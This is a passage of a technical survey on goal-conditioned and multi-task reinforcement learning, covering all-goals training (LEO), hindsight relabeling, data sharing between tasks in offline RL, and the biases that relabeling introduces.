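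Research on other networks supports the general idea, although "late fusion" there usually means a milder separation, in which the network still takes the goal as an input but encodes it separately and combines it with the state in its last few layers. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) tested this on puzzles in which pressing a button also changes its neighbours, with images for both the state and the goal. An agent whose network received the two images stacked together solved 22% of the smaller puzzles and 65% of the larger ones. With the same learning algorithm and separate encoders, it solved none of either size. The results were more mixed when the agent received a list of numbers instead of an image. The paper's own goal encoding then did as well as the raw goal on the smaller puzzles and better on the larger ones, but the four other encodings it tested all did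 worse than the raw goal on the larger ones.

*ViNT* (2023), which trained a network to navigate from camera images, also found that early fusion worked best. Navigation depends on how the current view differs from the goal image, and a network that encodes the two separately has to reconstruct that difference afterwards. Late fusion, however, made the network easier to adapt to a new kind of goal.

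*DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument mathematically. For tasks where the best action depends on the difference between state and goal, it derives a looser upper bound on the complexity of a late-fusion policy than on that of a policy that receives the difference directly. Lei, Yang and colleagues note that comparing upper bounds does not prove late fusion is worse. When they let a late-fusion agent's encoding of the goal change with the current state, success in a large maze rose from 28% to 82%, but success at moving two cubes fell from 60% to 35%. A component designed to highlight differences between state and goal contributed almost nothing to the improvement in the maze, so the experiment gives only limited support to the explanation that motivated it.

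*SUN* (2026), however, reports that separate layers for state and goal were necessary in its environments. With shared layers, the network assigned value to goals that looked close to the current state but that the agent could not reach. Q-map's success also suggests that late fusion is not always a defect.

Late fusion is a plausible explanation of LEO's trouble with easy goals, but Matthews and colleagues did not isolate its effect. LEO also learns about finding a tree mostly from attempts at other goals, while the goal-input networks learn about it largely from attempts to find one, which may give them more accurate values along the routes they actually take. Separating the two explanations would require training a goal-input network on all 512 goals, which was too slow to run.

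### A teacher and a student

The remedy, Dual LEO, keeps the all-goals network and adds an ordinary one that takes the goal as an input. Both learn from the same stream of experience. In the version built on PQN, the agent chooses actions by a weighted average of their values,

$$\alpha\, Q_{\text{LEO}}(s,a,g) + (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{input}}(s,a,g),$$

and the best weight that Matthews and colleagues found was $\alpha = 0.3$.

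Even this small weight lets LEO determine the agent's choice when the other network gives every action about the same value. Suppose the agent has never reached a certain goal on command, and LEO values two actions at 0.2 and 0.1. The goal-input network has had no successes to learn from, so it values both at about 0. The weighted averages are 0.06 and 0.03, and the agent takes the first action. Once the agent has succeeded a few times, the goal-input network might value the actions at 0.5 and 0.8. The averages become 0.41 and 0.59, and the agent switches to the second action, although LEO's values have not changed.

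Training followed this pattern for the goal of holding one piece of coal, which PQN alone never achieved. Matthews and colleagues tested the two halves of the agent separately during training. LEO began to find coal early but never became good at it. Its early successes let the combined agent collect some coal on command. The goal-input network learned from these examples and became much more reliable than LEO. After a billion steps of the full game, the combined agent succeeded at this goal 57% of the time.

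Coal was a hand-picked example, but a snapshot of all 136 goals in Craftax-Classic after 50 million steps shows the same pattern. The goal-input network did better on most goals that the agent had already learned well. Only LEO ever succeeded on the nine goals with the lowest success rates above zero.

In the version built on PPO, LEO never chooses the agent's actions. Instead, an additional training term pushes PPO's policy towards the action that LEO ranks highest, and this push weakens during training. Matthews and colleagues also tried pulling PPO's value estimates towards LEO's, but the best strength for that pull was zero.

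The PPO version of Dual LEO finished first on both goal sets, narrowly on the small one and by a wide margin on the large one. It had a slight tuning advantage, because Matthews and colleagues searched 100 settings each for PPO, PQN and LEO, then started Dual LEO from the best of these and searched further. The extra tuning might explain the narrow win but is unlikely to explain the wide one.

Even so, Dual LEO failed at much of the full game. After a billion steps, the PQN version nearly always collected wood, and it made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts. It reached the first level below the surface 20% of the time and almost never went deeper. Its success rate rounded to zero on more than 300 of the 512 goals.

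### How many goals are enough

The two goal sets belong to different versions of the game, so the number of goals might not explain the change in order between them. Matthews and colleagues checked this by training PPO and LEO in the full game on random subsets of its goals. PPO's average success fell steadily as the subsets grew, as expected if each goal gets a smaller share of the training. LEO's average levelled off above about 150 goals.

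That plateau doesn't quite fit the late-fusion explanation. If the network has to divide its computation among all the goals, we might expect another 350 goals to make it perform worse. Perhaps many of the added goals do little harm because the agent never gets near them, or perhaps better exploration makes up for the loss.

Exploration matters for some goals. Matthews and colleagues included the stone pickaxe in every subset of goals and found that agents made one more successfully when they had more goals. They suggest that the other goals serve as stepping stones. For instance, an agent that has just collected stone on command already has some of what it needs for the pickaxe. Adding goals therefore changes both what experience the agent gathers and how much it has to learn, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

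When Matthews and colleagues drew the commanded goals from the whole list, including goals the agent had never met, every method did much worse on the full game, but LEO and Dual LEO widened their lead. PPO learns almost nothing from attempting an impossible goal, while LEO can still learn from whatever happens during the attempt.

An all-goals update also needs the reward for every goal at every step, which can be hard to obtain outside a game. Matthews and colleagues therefore tried updating only a random share of the goals each time. LEO's performance declined gradually as the share shrank. Dual LEO did about as well with 60% of the goals as with all of them, so it may not need the full update.

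### Ant mazes

LEO needs one output for every goal, which rules out many kinds of goal. A grid with only ten values for each of the 25 numbers in the robot arm's state would need $10^{25}$ outputs. LEO also has no output for a goal missing from its list, whereas Veeriah and colleagues' network could attempt goals it had never trained on.

A position on a floor has only two coordinates, so a grid is practical there. Matthews and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that has to walk to a target in a maze. They replaced each target with the nearest point on a grid fine enough that reaching the point also counts as reaching the target. Because the ant's movements are continuous, it needs a second network to propose actions. That network proposes a different action for each goal, so training it requires a separate pass for each one. These passes brought back some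 of the computation that LEO was meant to avoid and reduced throughput by about 70%.

They combined LEO with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, and trained it for 50 million steps without LEO-specific tuning. In a small U-shaped maze, it beat all the other methods. In a larger maze, it roughly matched both contrastive reinforcement learning and soft actor-critic with hindsight relabeling. Adding a goal-input network, which had helped a lot in Craftax, made no noticeable difference.

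Matthews and colleagues conjecture that the hard part of an ant maze is learning to walk, and the position of the target matters much less. In Craftax, moving around takes a single command, but the goals require very different and often opposite behaviour. Matthews and colleagues did not test the conjecture, which they could have done by starting with a robot that could already walk. If it is right, the benefit of all-goals training depends on both the number of goals and how much the behaviour they require differs.

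## Sharing data between tasks with different rewards, and when it hurts

When a goal is a state to reach, the obvious new label for an attempt is the state the agent actually reached. Many robot tasks aren't defined by a state to reach. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-legged runner, the "half-cheetah", whose reward is a weighted mixture of forward speed, rotation, height and saved energy. Some weights reward sprinting, while others reward a front flip or standing still. Every attempt earns some reward under every choice of weights, so no choice stands out as the goal the attempt achieved.

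Researchers in this area call each reward function a task, even though the dynamics stay the same. The difficulty is deciding which tasks to train with each recorded transition.

### Inferring the task from the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function it seems to serve, reversing the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward function. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that hindsight relabeling is a case of inverse reinforcement learning. Their method treats each trajectory as if the agent had meant to do what it did, and infers which task the agent would have been attempting.

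They use a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely but no trajectory is ruled out. For a task $\psi$ with reward $r_\psi$, the probability of giving trajectory $\tau$ the label $\psi$ is

$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t,a_t) - \log Z(\psi)\right).$$

Here $p(\psi)$ is how often the task comes up. The normalising term $Z(\psi)$ sums the exponentiated total reward of every possible trajectory, weighted by how likely the trajectory is under the dynamics. Its logarithm is the highest score any policy can get on the task, counting both expected reward and a bonus for acting unpredictably. The exponent therefore compares the trajectory's total reward with this highest score, so a trajectory usually gets the label of a task for which it looks near-optimal.

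Suppose a robot can only run or jump in each attempt, and it has two equally common tasks. The running task gives a reward of 12 for a run and 10 for a jump. The jumping task gives a reward of 1 for a run and 4 for a jump.

| Trajectory | Candidate task | Total reward | $\log Z$ | Difference | Probability of this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Running | 12 | 12.13 | −0.13 | 95% |
| Run | Jumping | 1 | 4.05 | −3.05 | 5% |
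| Jump | Running | 10 | 12.13 | −2.13 | 11% |
| Jump | Jumping | 4 | 4.05 | −0.05 | 89% |

If the robot assigned each trajectory to the task that gives it the highest reward, both would go to the running task, which gives higher rewards whatever the robot does. The jumping task would get no data, even though one trajectory is a perfect jump. Li and colleagues give the extreme case of a task whose reward is always 1 higher than the highest reward from any other task, so it would receive every trajectory.

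Eysenbach and colleagues produced this failure on purpose by adding a constant to the reward for one of the half-cheetah's target speeds. They then relabeled recorded demonstrations and trained a policy to copy them. Without the normalising term, relabeling assigned a disproportionate share of the demonstrations to that speed, and the policy performed much worse. With the term, the constant made no difference, because it raises the trajectory's total reward and $\log Z$ by the same amount.

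Ordinary hindsight relabeling follows from the same formula. If the reward is 0 for an attempt that ends at the goal and minus infinity for any other attempt, the formula assigns all the probability to one label, the final state. This is the *final* strategy of Andrychowicz and colleagues. Eysenbach and colleagues say that such a reward is convenient for relabeling but is rarely what anyone cares about.

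They also prove that relabeling by this formula never moves the data further from what optimal policies for all the tasks would produce. Once the agent's policy is optimal, its experience already has the right labels, so relabeling has no effect. In this theory, the gain from relabeling disappears as the agent masters its tasks, however much or little skill those tasks share.

In practice the replay buffer usually holds single transitions, so Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the total reward with the agent's estimated value for each task, and estimated $Z$ from the other transitions in the batch. A transition can then be labeled with a goal that its trajectory never reached. In a small grid world, they recorded one path from A to B and another from C to D that crossed it. At A, their method treats both B and D as likely goals, since an agent could change paths at the crossing. Relabeling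 with final states never pairs A with D, and Q-learning on data relabeled that way failed to reach some of the goals.

On all six simulated goal-reaching tasks, relabeling with inverse reinforcement learning was at least as fast as relabeling with final states, future states or random goals. Random goals were competitive when the researchers tuned the number of updates, and final states did worse than random goals on some tasks. On much sparser versions of two of these tasks, only inverse reinforcement learning made progress. It also learned faster than random relabeling on three families of tasks with more general rewards, such as a walker rewarded for a mixture of height, speed, foot position and effort.

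In another experiment, they removed the task labels from sets of demonstrations, including 900 demonstrations of nine manipulation tasks, and trained policies to imitate them. A policy that copied all the demonstrations without a task input did no better than random behaviour, while one trained on inferred labels did far better. This doesn't prove that the tasks shared no goal-independent skill, because a policy that imitates several conflicting behaviours at once may fail even at the parts they share.

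### Ranking against earlier attempts

Li and colleagues reached a similar answer more directly. For each new trajectory, their method draws random candidate tasks and calculates the share of recent trajectories that the new one equals or beats on each task. It then relabels the trajectory with the task on which it ranks highest. In the example above, if the recent trajectories are one run and one jump, the jump equals or beats half of them on the running task and both on the jumping task, so it becomes jumping data.

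Only the order of the scores matters here, so adding a constant to a task's reward or multiplying it by ten doesn't change the ranking. Multiplying the reward does change the labels in Eysenbach and colleagues' formula, because it makes the probabilities more extreme. However, the ranking compares a trajectory only with the agent's own earlier ones, so a clumsy jump ranks first if all the earlier jumps were clumsier. This may even help early in training, because no near-optimal trajectories exist yet.

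Scoring every past trajectory on every candidate task is slow, so Li and colleagues also tried a faster rule, which takes a trajectory's reward on a task and subtracts the agent's estimate of what its current policy would earn on that task. They tested how well each rule could identify the true task among 100 candidates for each of 1,000 trajectories from a fully trained policy. The ranking rule came fairly close with only ten past trajectories for comparison. The faster rule was slightly more precise, except on tasks that put a heavy weight on saving energy, and choosing by raw reward did poorly.

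In all five environments, agents trained with either rule learned faster and ended with better policies than agents trained with random relabeling or none. In one environment, a point has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Ordinary hindsight relabeling can move the goal to the end of a curved path, but it leaves the obstacle where it was. The ranking rule also moved the obstacle inside the curve, which made the detour worthwhile.

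### When the agent has to discover its task

In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent has to work out its task by exploring for a few attempts, then adapt its policy. A trajectory with a very low reward may be very useful if it reveals the task, so relabeling by reward can go wrong even with the right normalisation.

Wan, Peng and Gangwani (2021), in *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot that starts in the middle of a square and has a goal in one of the four corners. Each task has a penalty zone in its own quarter of the square. In one trajectory, the robot hovers over the top-right penalty zone. The trajectory earns −58 on the top-right task and −20 on each of the others, so a rule based on reward would probably assign it to one of the others. But the penalty identifies the top-right task. After adapting to this trajectory, the agent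 can expect to earn about −756 on the top-right task and between −931 and −1,015 on the others.

Wan and colleagues therefore keep the formula of Eysenbach and colleagues but replace the trajectory's reward with the expected reward after adaptation. This generally improved learning on five robot tasks with sparse rewards. When the reward was informative at every step, no form of relabeling made a difference on two of three tasks, probably because the agent can identify the task immediately from such a reward.

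In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, the agent infers its task from a batch of transitions, so the whole batch needs the same label. If each transition had its own label, as in the robot arm's training, the agent would treat evidence about many tasks as evidence about one. One solution is to draw the batch from a single attempt and label all of it with a state that the attempt reached. Agents trained this way with sparse rewards did about as well as agents trained with hand-made rewards based on distance.

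### Twelve tasks on real robots

Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) tried the equivalent of an all-goals update in *MT-Opt*, using seven physical robot arms and 12 tasks, and it did worse than sharing no data between tasks. In eight of the tasks the robot lifts an object, either any object or a particular one such as a plastic carrot, and in the other four it places an object on a divided plate. A classifier uses the final camera image of an attempt to classify it as a success or failure at each task. Training the classifier took about 5,000 labeled images per task, but afterwards the researchers could score any attempt for any task.

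They trained one network for all 12 tasks on a fixed set of recorded attempts and compared three ways of sharing the data. Each task could use only its own attempts, attempts from all tasks, or attempts from tasks involving the same skill, such as lifting or placing. They grouped the tasks by hand. They also tried rebalancing the training batches so that each task had an equal share and the ratio of successes to failures stayed constant.

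| Sharing | All 12 tasks, no rebalancing | Six scarcest tasks, no rebalancing | All 12 tasks, rebalanced | Six scarcest tasks, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 18% | 55% | 42% |
| Everything | 21% | 13% | 35% | 21% |
| Within a skill | 46% | 32% | 58% | 50% |

Kalashnikov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold on some tasks from sharing and rebalancing data together. Rebalancing alone raised the average from 32% to 55%. Selective sharing then added only 3 points to the average, but 8 points on the tasks with the least data.

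They attribute the harm from sharing all the data to dilution. An attempt to put a carrot on a plate counts as a failure at lifting a sausage, but it teaches the agent little about lifting one. Adding thousands of such attempts shrinks the share of near misses in the data, and the agent needs those to learn what separates success from failure.

Failures at related tasks can be valuable, however. A policy trained to lift a sausage on 12,000 successes and the 4,600 failures recorded for that task succeeded 3% of the time. The 12-task network, trained on the same successes plus a large number of failures from other tasks, reached 39%. Many of those failures were successful grasps of the wrong object. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the extra failures. But the 12-task network also shared its weights across tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of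 the extra failures.

### Five tasks out of nine

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause of such harm in a simpler setting. A simulated two-legged walker has to run forward, run backward or jump, and learns offline, from recordings alone. The researchers built three collections of recordings, from an expert policy, a mediocre policy, and the successive policies of an agent early in its training (called "mixed" below). They compared training each task on its own recordings with training it on all three tasks' recordings, relabeled with that task's rewards.

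| Collection | Task and its own data | Return without sharing | Return with all data shared | Divergence from the data, before → after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward, mixed | 999 | 966 | 3.7 → 10.4 |
| 1 | Backward, mixed | 1,299 | 1,148 | 4.6 → 12.7 |
| 1 | Jump, mixed | 1,603 | 1,225 | 3.6 → 15.9 |
| 2 | Forward, mediocre | 297 | 849 | 6.5 → 11.8 |
| 2 | Backward, mediocre | 208 | 600 | 4.4 → 10.1 |
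| 2 | Jump, mediocre | 351 | 776 | 5.6 → 21.3 |
| 3 | Forward, mixed | 590 | 701 | 1.5 → 7.8 |
| 3 | Backward, mediocre | 615 | 757 | 1.9 → 12.2 |
| 3 | Jump, expert | 1,575 | 885 | 3.1 → 27.5 |

Sharing helped on five of the nine tasks. The worst loss was on jumping in the third collection, where the return fell by nearly half even though every reward was correct and the jumping data was still there. The agent had 5,000 transitions of near-perfect jumping and about 141,000 of inferior running.

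Yu and colleagues explain this by distribution shift, the difference between the policy that gathered the data and the policy the agent is learning. An offline agent cannot try an action to find out whether its estimated value is right. If it overestimates an action that the recordings don't contain, nothing corrects the error, and the policy comes to prefer that action. Offline methods therefore hold the policy close to the data, in effect by solving

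$$\max_\pi \; J_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) - \alpha\, D(\pi, \pi_\beta),$$

where $J_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$ is the policy's estimated return given the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $\pi_\beta$ is the mixture of behaviour in the data, $D$ measures how far the policy departs from it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Sharing changes $\pi_\beta$. After sharing, about 97% of the jumping task's data shows a robot running, and the penalty that kept the policy close to expert jumping now pulls it towards mediocre running.

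More data also helps the agent estimate values more accurately in states that the recordings cover well. Whether sharing helps depends on which effect is larger. The divergence in the last column isn't enough to determine this, because it rose in all nine cases. It rose sharply even for jumping in the second collection, where the return more than doubled.

The quality of a task's own data fits the results better. For each of the three tasks, sharing helped when the return without it was low and hurt when that return was high. This agrees with the account of Yu and colleagues, because a pull towards mediocre behaviour does little harm if the agent's own data is no better. Nine results from one simulated robot are weak evidence, though, and something besides sharing affected them. Two sets of mediocre backward-running data with the same number of transitions gave returns of 208 and 615 without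 sharing.

### Choosing which transitions to share

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose, conservative data sharing, looks at each transition separately. To decide whether a transition from another task should join the data for task $i$, it relabels the reward and computes a conservative value $\hat{Q}(s,a,i)$, an estimate that deliberately errs on the low side for unfamiliar actions. The transition joins if

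$$\hat{Q}(s,a,i) \;\geq\; P_{k\%}\left\{\hat{Q}(s',a',i) : (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}_i\right\},$$

meaning that it looks at least as valuable as the top $k$ per cent of the task's own data $\mathcal{D}_i$. In this formula $s'$ and $a'$ stand for any state and action in that data. The agent repeats the selection as its estimates improve. One transition may join several tasks or none, whereas the method of Eysenbach and colleagues draws a single label for each.

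On the third collection, the selection raised the average return to 1,014, compared with 927 without sharing and 781 with everything shared. The return on jumping recovered to 1,418, still below the 1,575 that the agent achieved on its own jumping data. On four tasks in which a robot arm opens and closes a door and a drawer, average success was 33% without sharing, 59% with everything shared and 70% with selection. A stricter rule, which shared a transition only if it reduced the distribution shift, discarded too much data. It reached 49% on the robot arm tasks and failed completely in three of four maze settings.

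Inverse reinforcement learning did poorly on the arm tasks, at 33%. But this may not be a fair test of the original method, because Yu and colleagues say their version assigns each transition to the task with the highest value, and they don't mention a normalising term.

They also ran ten lifting and placing tasks in a simulation modelled on the robots of Kalashnikov and colleagues. Sharing everything succeeded 66% of the time, sharing nothing 61%, grouping tasks by skill 62%, and selection 75%. The margins of error are about 7 points, so the first three are hard to tell apart, but sharing everything clearly wasn't disastrous, as it had been on the physical robots. The simulated data was more even, since the researchers trained each task to a moderate level before pooling the recordings.

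Like all relabeling, these methods need rewards for tasks that nobody was attempting, which *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a strong assumption, since labeling rewards is expensive. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) avoid this by giving all the unlabeled data a reward of zero. These labels are sometimes wrong, but the extra data often makes up for the error. When rewards are sparse and either 0 or 1, most of the labels are right, because most transitions from other tasks would earn zero anyway.

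### Harm from shared weights

Data sharing can hurt even if every task has its own network, as when data from mediocre running makes a jumping policy worse. Tasks that share weights can also interfere with each other without sharing any data, because they require different changes to the same parameters. A task's gradient is the direction in which training would move the weights to improve that task. If two tasks' gradients point in opposing directions, a step that helps one makes the other worse. If late fusion caused the trouble that Matthews and colleagues had with easy goals, that would be a harm from shared weights.

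To separate the effects of sharing data and sharing network weights, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. Kalashnikov and colleagues did this in both directions. They compared rules for sharing data using the same 12-task network throughout, so the harm from sharing everything came from the data. In another experiment, they trained a network on just two of the tasks, lifting any object and placing it anywhere on the plate, but let it use the relevant recordings from all 12. The 12-task network, trained on the same recordings, did better at both, with 89% against 82% for lifting and 85% against 63% for placing, so sharing weights helped on these robots.

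These problems have different remedies. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts conservative data sharing with HarmoDT. Conservative data sharing chooses better transitions to share, which may not resolve a conflict over weights. HarmoDT learns which of the shared weights each task should use, but this doesn't remove misleading data.

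The two problems can still make each other worse. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) pools recordings from robots with different bodies. Different bodies have different dynamics, so one robot's transitions are not valid evidence for another, and the harm must come through the shared weights. Yet the gradients of different robots conflicted more often when more of the data came from poor policies. Better data might therefore reduce a problem that looks like a lack of network capacity.

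### Sharing everything with pessimistic values

Conservative data sharing can discard most of the recordings. In *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep all of them and change how the agent learns. They argue that sharing data hurts because the policy is held close to the data, and that the agent should avoid only actions whose consequences it can't estimate.

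Their agent trains several value networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where data is plentiful and to disagree where it is scarce, so the standard deviation of their estimates, $\Gamma$, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The target for each update becomes

$$r + \gamma\left[Q(s',a') - \beta\,\Gamma(s',a')\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent also lowers its values for actions that its policy proposes but the recordings may lack, again in proportion to the disagreement.

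Recordings of mediocre running no longer pull a jumping policy towards running, and can only reduce the uncertainty about what running does. Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In these environments, adding data never raises the uncertainty, so the guaranteed limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one cannot get worse. If the added data contains nothing that an optimal policy would do, the limit does not change. The proof covers a worst-case bound under idealised conditions, and a real network could still do worse with more data.

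Bai and colleagues found that, with the new method, sharing improved results in every setting they tried with a simulated arm that reaches in different directions, while the same sharing did poorly with a conventional offline method. With a simulated walker, the new method generally beat conservative data sharing, most clearly when the task's own data came from random or mediocre policies. It gained little with expert data. The nine earlier results depended on the task's own data in the same way, but here the losses mostly disappeared. The test suited the method because the shared recordings always covered a whole training run, and so a wide range of behaviour. Bai and colleagues also had to write their own version of conservative data sharing because its code was not public.

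Overestimated actions remain a concern in recent work. *CDCP* (2026) notes that these errors are worse with several tasks, because the agent must estimate several value functions from the same fixed data.

Other recent papers try to prove when sharing must help, usually by assuming that the tasks have a simple common structure. In *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026), the tasks have the same dynamics and their rewards are "low-rank", meaning that each is a different mixture of the same few components. The agent first learns to gather informative data without any reward, then uses that data to estimate the rewards for all the tasks together. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) instead assumes that the tasks share a compact description of states and actions. It shows that reusing this description lets an agent learn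 a new task from fewer samples than starting from scratch.

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) share data between tasks to improve inverse reinforcement learning, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to decide how to share data. They observe several agents with different rewards in the same environment and again assume that the rewards are low-rank. No single agent then has to visit every state, as long as other agents visit the states it misses. In their experiments, the method recovered an agent's rewards even in states that agent had not visited. All three guarantees assume that the tasks share a certain structure, so they show what an agent can gain from that structure but not how much of it real tasks have.

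## Errors that relabeling introduces and how to spot them

Pooled data can make a policy worse even when every reward in it is correct, as happened with the jumping walker. Hindsight relabeling can also teach an agent something false, because the new goal depends on how the attempt turned out.

### Lucky outcomes

Suppose an agent has to cross a river. It can jump, which gets it to the far bank in one step with probability 0.1. Otherwise it falls in the water and the attempt ends downstream. It can also take a bridge, which always gets it across in five steps. The reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.95 per step. The jump is worth 0.1, and the bridge is worth $0.95^4$, or about 0.81, because its reward comes four steps later.

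Now suppose the agent jumps 100 times and we relabel each attempt with the place where it ended. About ten jumps get the label "far bank", and all ten count as successes. The other 90 get the label "downstream", so the agent never learns from them that jumping is a bad way to cross. It therefore values the jump at 1 and prefers it to the bridge. *USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias. In its simulated driving task, an agent trained with ordinary hindsight relabeling learned to run red lights.

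They also derive the size of the distortion. Leaving out the commanded goal and the number of steps remaining, which also matter, the chance of the next state $s'$ among transitions labeled with goal $g$ is

$$p(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{p(g \mid s')}{p(g \mid s,a)}\; p(s' \mid s,a).$$

Here $p(g \mid s')$ is the chance that relabeling picks $g$ once the agent is in $s'$, and $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the chance before the action takes effect. For a jump that lands on the far bank, the ratio of the first to the second is 1/0.1 = 10, which raises the true probability of 0.1 to 1.

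In a deterministic environment, the state and action fix the next state, so the ratio is always 1. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that hindsight relabeling is unbiased in such environments if the agent can get from any state to any goal. This helps explain why it works so well on simulated robot arms. They also show that it can fail badly in other environments. They take any finite environment and add one action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, relabeling records a success in a single step, so the agent overvalues this action for every goal and learns to take it every time.

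Keeping some commanded goals in the data reduces the bias, because those labels include failures, but this protection weakens as the number of goals grows. Suppose the far bank is the commanded goal in all 100 attempts, and the agent stores each jump once with that goal and four times with the place it reached. The label "far bank" then covers 50 successes and 90 failures, which gives the jump a value of about 0.36. That is too high, but the agent still takes the bridge. If the far bank is only one of 20 commanded goals and the agent jumps equally often for all of them, only about five jumps carry it as their commanded goal. The 40 relabeled successes far outnumber these, so the value rises to 0.9 and the agent jumps.

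With continuous goals, an agent may never pursue exactly the same goal twice. Schramm and colleagues prove that the bias still disappears for commanded goals if the value function takes two goals as inputs, the one the policy pursues and the one that determines the reward. An attempt almost never lands exactly on its commanded goal, so when the two inputs are equal, the transition must have kept its original label. But a network's estimate for one goal also depends on its training for nearby goals, so removing the bias can take an impractical amount of data.

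### Two corrections

Blier and Ollivier remove the bias by drawing goals independently of the trajectory. This would normally bring back the sparse-reward problem. In a noisy environment with $n$ dimensions, the chance of landing within $\varepsilon$ of a given goal shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^n$, so halving the tolerance in six dimensions makes success 64 times rarer. Their algorithm, δ-DQN, calculates the average effect of the reward instead of waiting for the agent to receive it. Each transition raises the estimate for the goal that the current state achieves and applies a Q-learning update to the estimate for a randomly drawn goal. The result is a probability density instead of a probability, but it still ranks the actions correctly for any one goal. However, the updates are noisier than with hindsight relabeling.

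USHER keeps the hindsight goals, mixes in random ones, and weights each transition by

$$W = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha\, p(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, p(g \mid s')},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of random goals. Suppose half of the jumps labeled "far bank" got that label at random and half got it in hindsight. A tenth of the randomly labeled jumps succeeded and so did all of the hindsight-labeled ones, which makes 55% overall. The formula gives each success a weight of about 0.18 and each failure a weight of 2. The weighted share of successes is then 0.55 × 0.18, or 0.1, which is the true value.

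The agent has to learn these probabilities too, and extreme weights make training noisy. Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by keeping the weights between about 0.77 and 1.3, which probably leaves some of the bias in place. In a simulated ball-throwing task with a 50% chance of wind, the robot still succeeded 75% of the time with USHER, compared with 55% with ordinary hindsight relabeling. On robot-arm tasks with no randomness, the two methods did equally well. A physical wheeled robot reached six of ten goals with USHER and four of ten without, but ten trials are too few to show which method is better. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Its guarantee also requires the state to contain everything relevant to the outcome. In the throwing task, where the wind stayed the same throughout each attempt, its value estimates were too low.

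One can detect hindsight bias by comparing the value the agent predicts at the start of an attempt with the discounted reward it then collects for its commanded goal. Q-learning can overestimate values for other reasons, so it also helps to vary the amount of randomness and check whether the overestimate changes. When Schramm and colleagues added more noise to a simulated car's actions, ordinary relabeling overestimated the values more.

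### Copying relabeled trajectories

An agent can also use relabeled data without learning a value function. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) proposed goal-conditioned supervised learning, in which the agent relabels each attempt with states it reached and trains its policy to predict the recorded action from the current state and the new goal. It then gathers more attempts with the updated policy and repeats. The paper reports that this simple method often outperforms more complex algorithms.

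It's less clear what such a policy is optimising. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that, with unlimited data, copying produces the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\; Q^{\beta}(s,a,g).$$

The first factor, $\beta(a \mid s)$, is how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over all the goals it was pursuing. The second is the discounted chance of reaching $g$ after that action if the agent continues with the same average behaviour. Copying therefore averages the policies for different goals, then shifts the average towards actions that tend to lead to $g$. The shift always helps, but the averaging can reduce performance by more than the shift improves it.

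Suppose an agent makes a single move. Going left ends at A 60% of the time and at B 40% of the time, and going right does the reverse. The best policy goes left for A and right for B, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose this policy gathers the data and is told to reach A and B equally often. Among the attempts that end at A, 60% went left, and the other 40% went right and got lucky. A policy that copies these attempts goes left only 60% of the time when told to reach A, so it succeeds 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

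Copying has made the best possible policy worse, and more data or a larger network would not help, because 52% is what perfect copying achieves. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues give a continuous-action example in which the policy's return falls by about 13%, and they prove that in some environments the policy gets worse with every round. Q-learning alone wouldn't fix the two-move example, because every move relabeled with A did end at A, so left and right would both have a value of 1. The agent also needs training data with commanded goals, or a correction for chance.

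Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exactly copying successful attempts never makes a policy worse. This only appears to contradict the result above, because Russo considers a single policy and a single definition of success, so there are no policies to average. In the two-move example, the average policy goes left half the time and reaches A 50% of the time, and copying raises that to 52%. The copied policy is worse only than the goal-conditioned policy that gathered the data.

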